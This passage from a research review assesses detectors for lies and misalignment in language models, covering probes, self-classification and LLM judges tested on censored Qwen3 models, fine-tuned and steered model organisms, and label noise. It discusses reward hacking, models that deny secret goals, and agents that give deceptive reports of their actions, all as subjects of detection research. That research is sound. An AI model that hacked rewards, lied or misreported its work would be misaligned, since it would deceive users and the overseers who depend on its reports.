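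Detectors have rarely been tested on models like these. Duzan and Stickland ran their monitor on checkpoints from this project, but looked for the influence of stray remarks instead of cheating or misalignment. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested whether a monitor transfers between fine-tuned models, but the fine-tuning examples planted the cheating directly. The monitor learned from one model fine-tuned entirely on examples of cheating and one fine-tuned on none, and the researchers tested it on models whose training data contained 5% to 90% such examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention other recent work that uses probes to detect reward hacking in coding tasks. But MacDiarmid and colleagues' result makes it urgent to detect the broader misalignment that may follow cheating, which is a different task from detecting the cheating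 itself.

### Censored models as test cases

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent certain political subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses this censorship as a source of falsehoods that no safety researcher planted. The censorship is presumably deliberate, but nobody designed it to be easy or hard for a detector to catch.

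Two Qwen3 models answered 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. Their answers were often false but occasionally true, which suggests that they had learned the facts. Fine-tuning the smaller model to be honest gave stronger evidence. The fine-tuning data was unrelated to these subjects and couldn't have taught it the facts, yet the share of known facts that appeared across ten answers per question rose from 26% to 73%.

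The simplest detector worked best. The researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking GPT-4.1 mini, which is uncensored. Asking a model directly to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

Casademunt and colleagues also tried probes like Apollo's, fitted to true statements that followed an instruction to give either factual or false information. On the smaller model, these probes were about as accurate as asking the model to classify its own answers, and on the larger one they were somewhat less accurate. This is the best evidence that a probe built on artificial cases can work on falsehoods that come from ordinary training. But the researchers chose among ten versions of the instructions, and among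 the layers, partly by how well the probes did on ten other censored questions, so natural cases helped somewhat in selecting the probes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their own probes on the same 90 questions with six models. On every model except the smallest, all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98. However, the researchers kept only answers that a judge rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for containing a falsehood.

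Censored answers may also be an easy kind of lie to detect. Anyone who knows the history can spot them from the text, and a probe might partly be responding to the style of an official statement. A model that denies having a secret goal gives no such clue, since an honest model without one would say the same thing.

### Labeling lies without knowing the intent

Researchers know roughly what behavior they have planted in a model, but in natural cases they have to infer it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a related reason for using model organisms instead of natural cases: the truth about natural misalignment is often unknown, and other explanations are hard to rule out.

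One way to proceed is to ask what the model believed, leaving aside what it wanted. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a knowing falsehood if the model believes it is false, and accept three kinds of evidence for the belief:

- The conversation itself contains clear evidence of the truth, such as the result of a search.
- The model gives the true answer when the pressure to lie is removed and nothing else changes.
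- The model did well in training that it could only have mastered by learning the fact.

Luikham's factory log meets the first condition, because the prompt states that the guard failed. To meet the second, Hollinsworth and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and counted "yes" as a lie. With the larger models, their most complex probe scored near the maximum at detecting these lies, but so did a comparison of the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no".

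Zhang and colleagues label deception without considering what the agent believes. Their judge compares each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done by that turn, and counts it as deceptive if it would seriously mislead the user. An honestly reported failure doesn't count. This makes the labels much easier to check, but they can't distinguish a lie from a careless mistake. If an agent loses track and wrongly reports that it deleted some emails, a good lie detector shouldn't flag the report, but the benchmark would count that as a miss.

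Both approaches usually rely on a language model as judge, and its instructions can change the result considerably. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the judge rated 57.5% of a trained model's answers deceptive with one prompt and 74.0% of the same answers with a stricter prompt. A person who reviewed the 33 disagreements without seeing either verdict agreed with the verdict from the stricter prompt in 28 of them.

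Luikham hand-labeled 120 answers and agreed with the judge about fabrication in 85% of them and about omission in 82%. Agreement was about 87% for unsteered and moderately steered answers but 73% at the highest steering strength, where the text was less coherent. The judge was also too lenient about damaged text. Among answers rated below 90 for coherence, its average score was 49.8, compared with the human's 24.3. Labels for strongly steered test cases may therefore be less reliable than labels for the natural cases that the test cases are supposed to represent.

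Wrong labels limit how good any detector can look. Suppose half the cases are lies and a random share *e* of the labels in each group is wrong. A perfect detector would then have

balanced accuracy = AUROC = 1 − *e*

With 10% of labels wrong, both would be 0.90. Label errors could explain part of the drop from instructed to spontaneous lies in Luikham's results, since the instructed labels didn't come from a judge. But real errors are unlikely to be random, because judges probably make most of them on subtle cases, where detectors also struggle.

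Keeping only clear cases reduces the errors but also removes the lies that are hardest to detect. This may largely explain why probes look excellent on censored answers and almost useless on the subtle deceptions in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. A more informative test would report detection separately for blatant, moderate and subtle lies, with human labels for at least some of each.

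### No common test so far

No published study appears to score the same detectors on steered, fine-tuned and natural cases of one behavior. The closest is by Hollinsworth and colleagues, who used the same types of probe on instructed sabotage, answers changed by a hint, denials by fine-tuned models, and censorship. These are different behaviors, and none of the cases involved steering.

Their results suggest that natural cases aren't always harder to detect than planted ones. The probes scored at least 0.98 on most censored models, compared with a median of 0.91 on the fine-tuned ones. But each test used a different behavior, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from how the behavior arose and how much from how visible it is.

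Luikham had most of what a common test would need, including instructed, spontaneous and steered lies from the same model about similar scenarios, and probes that had already scored the first two kinds. The missing steps were running those probes on the steered answers, with controls for the injected vector, and fine-tuning a copy of the model to tell the same kinds of lie.
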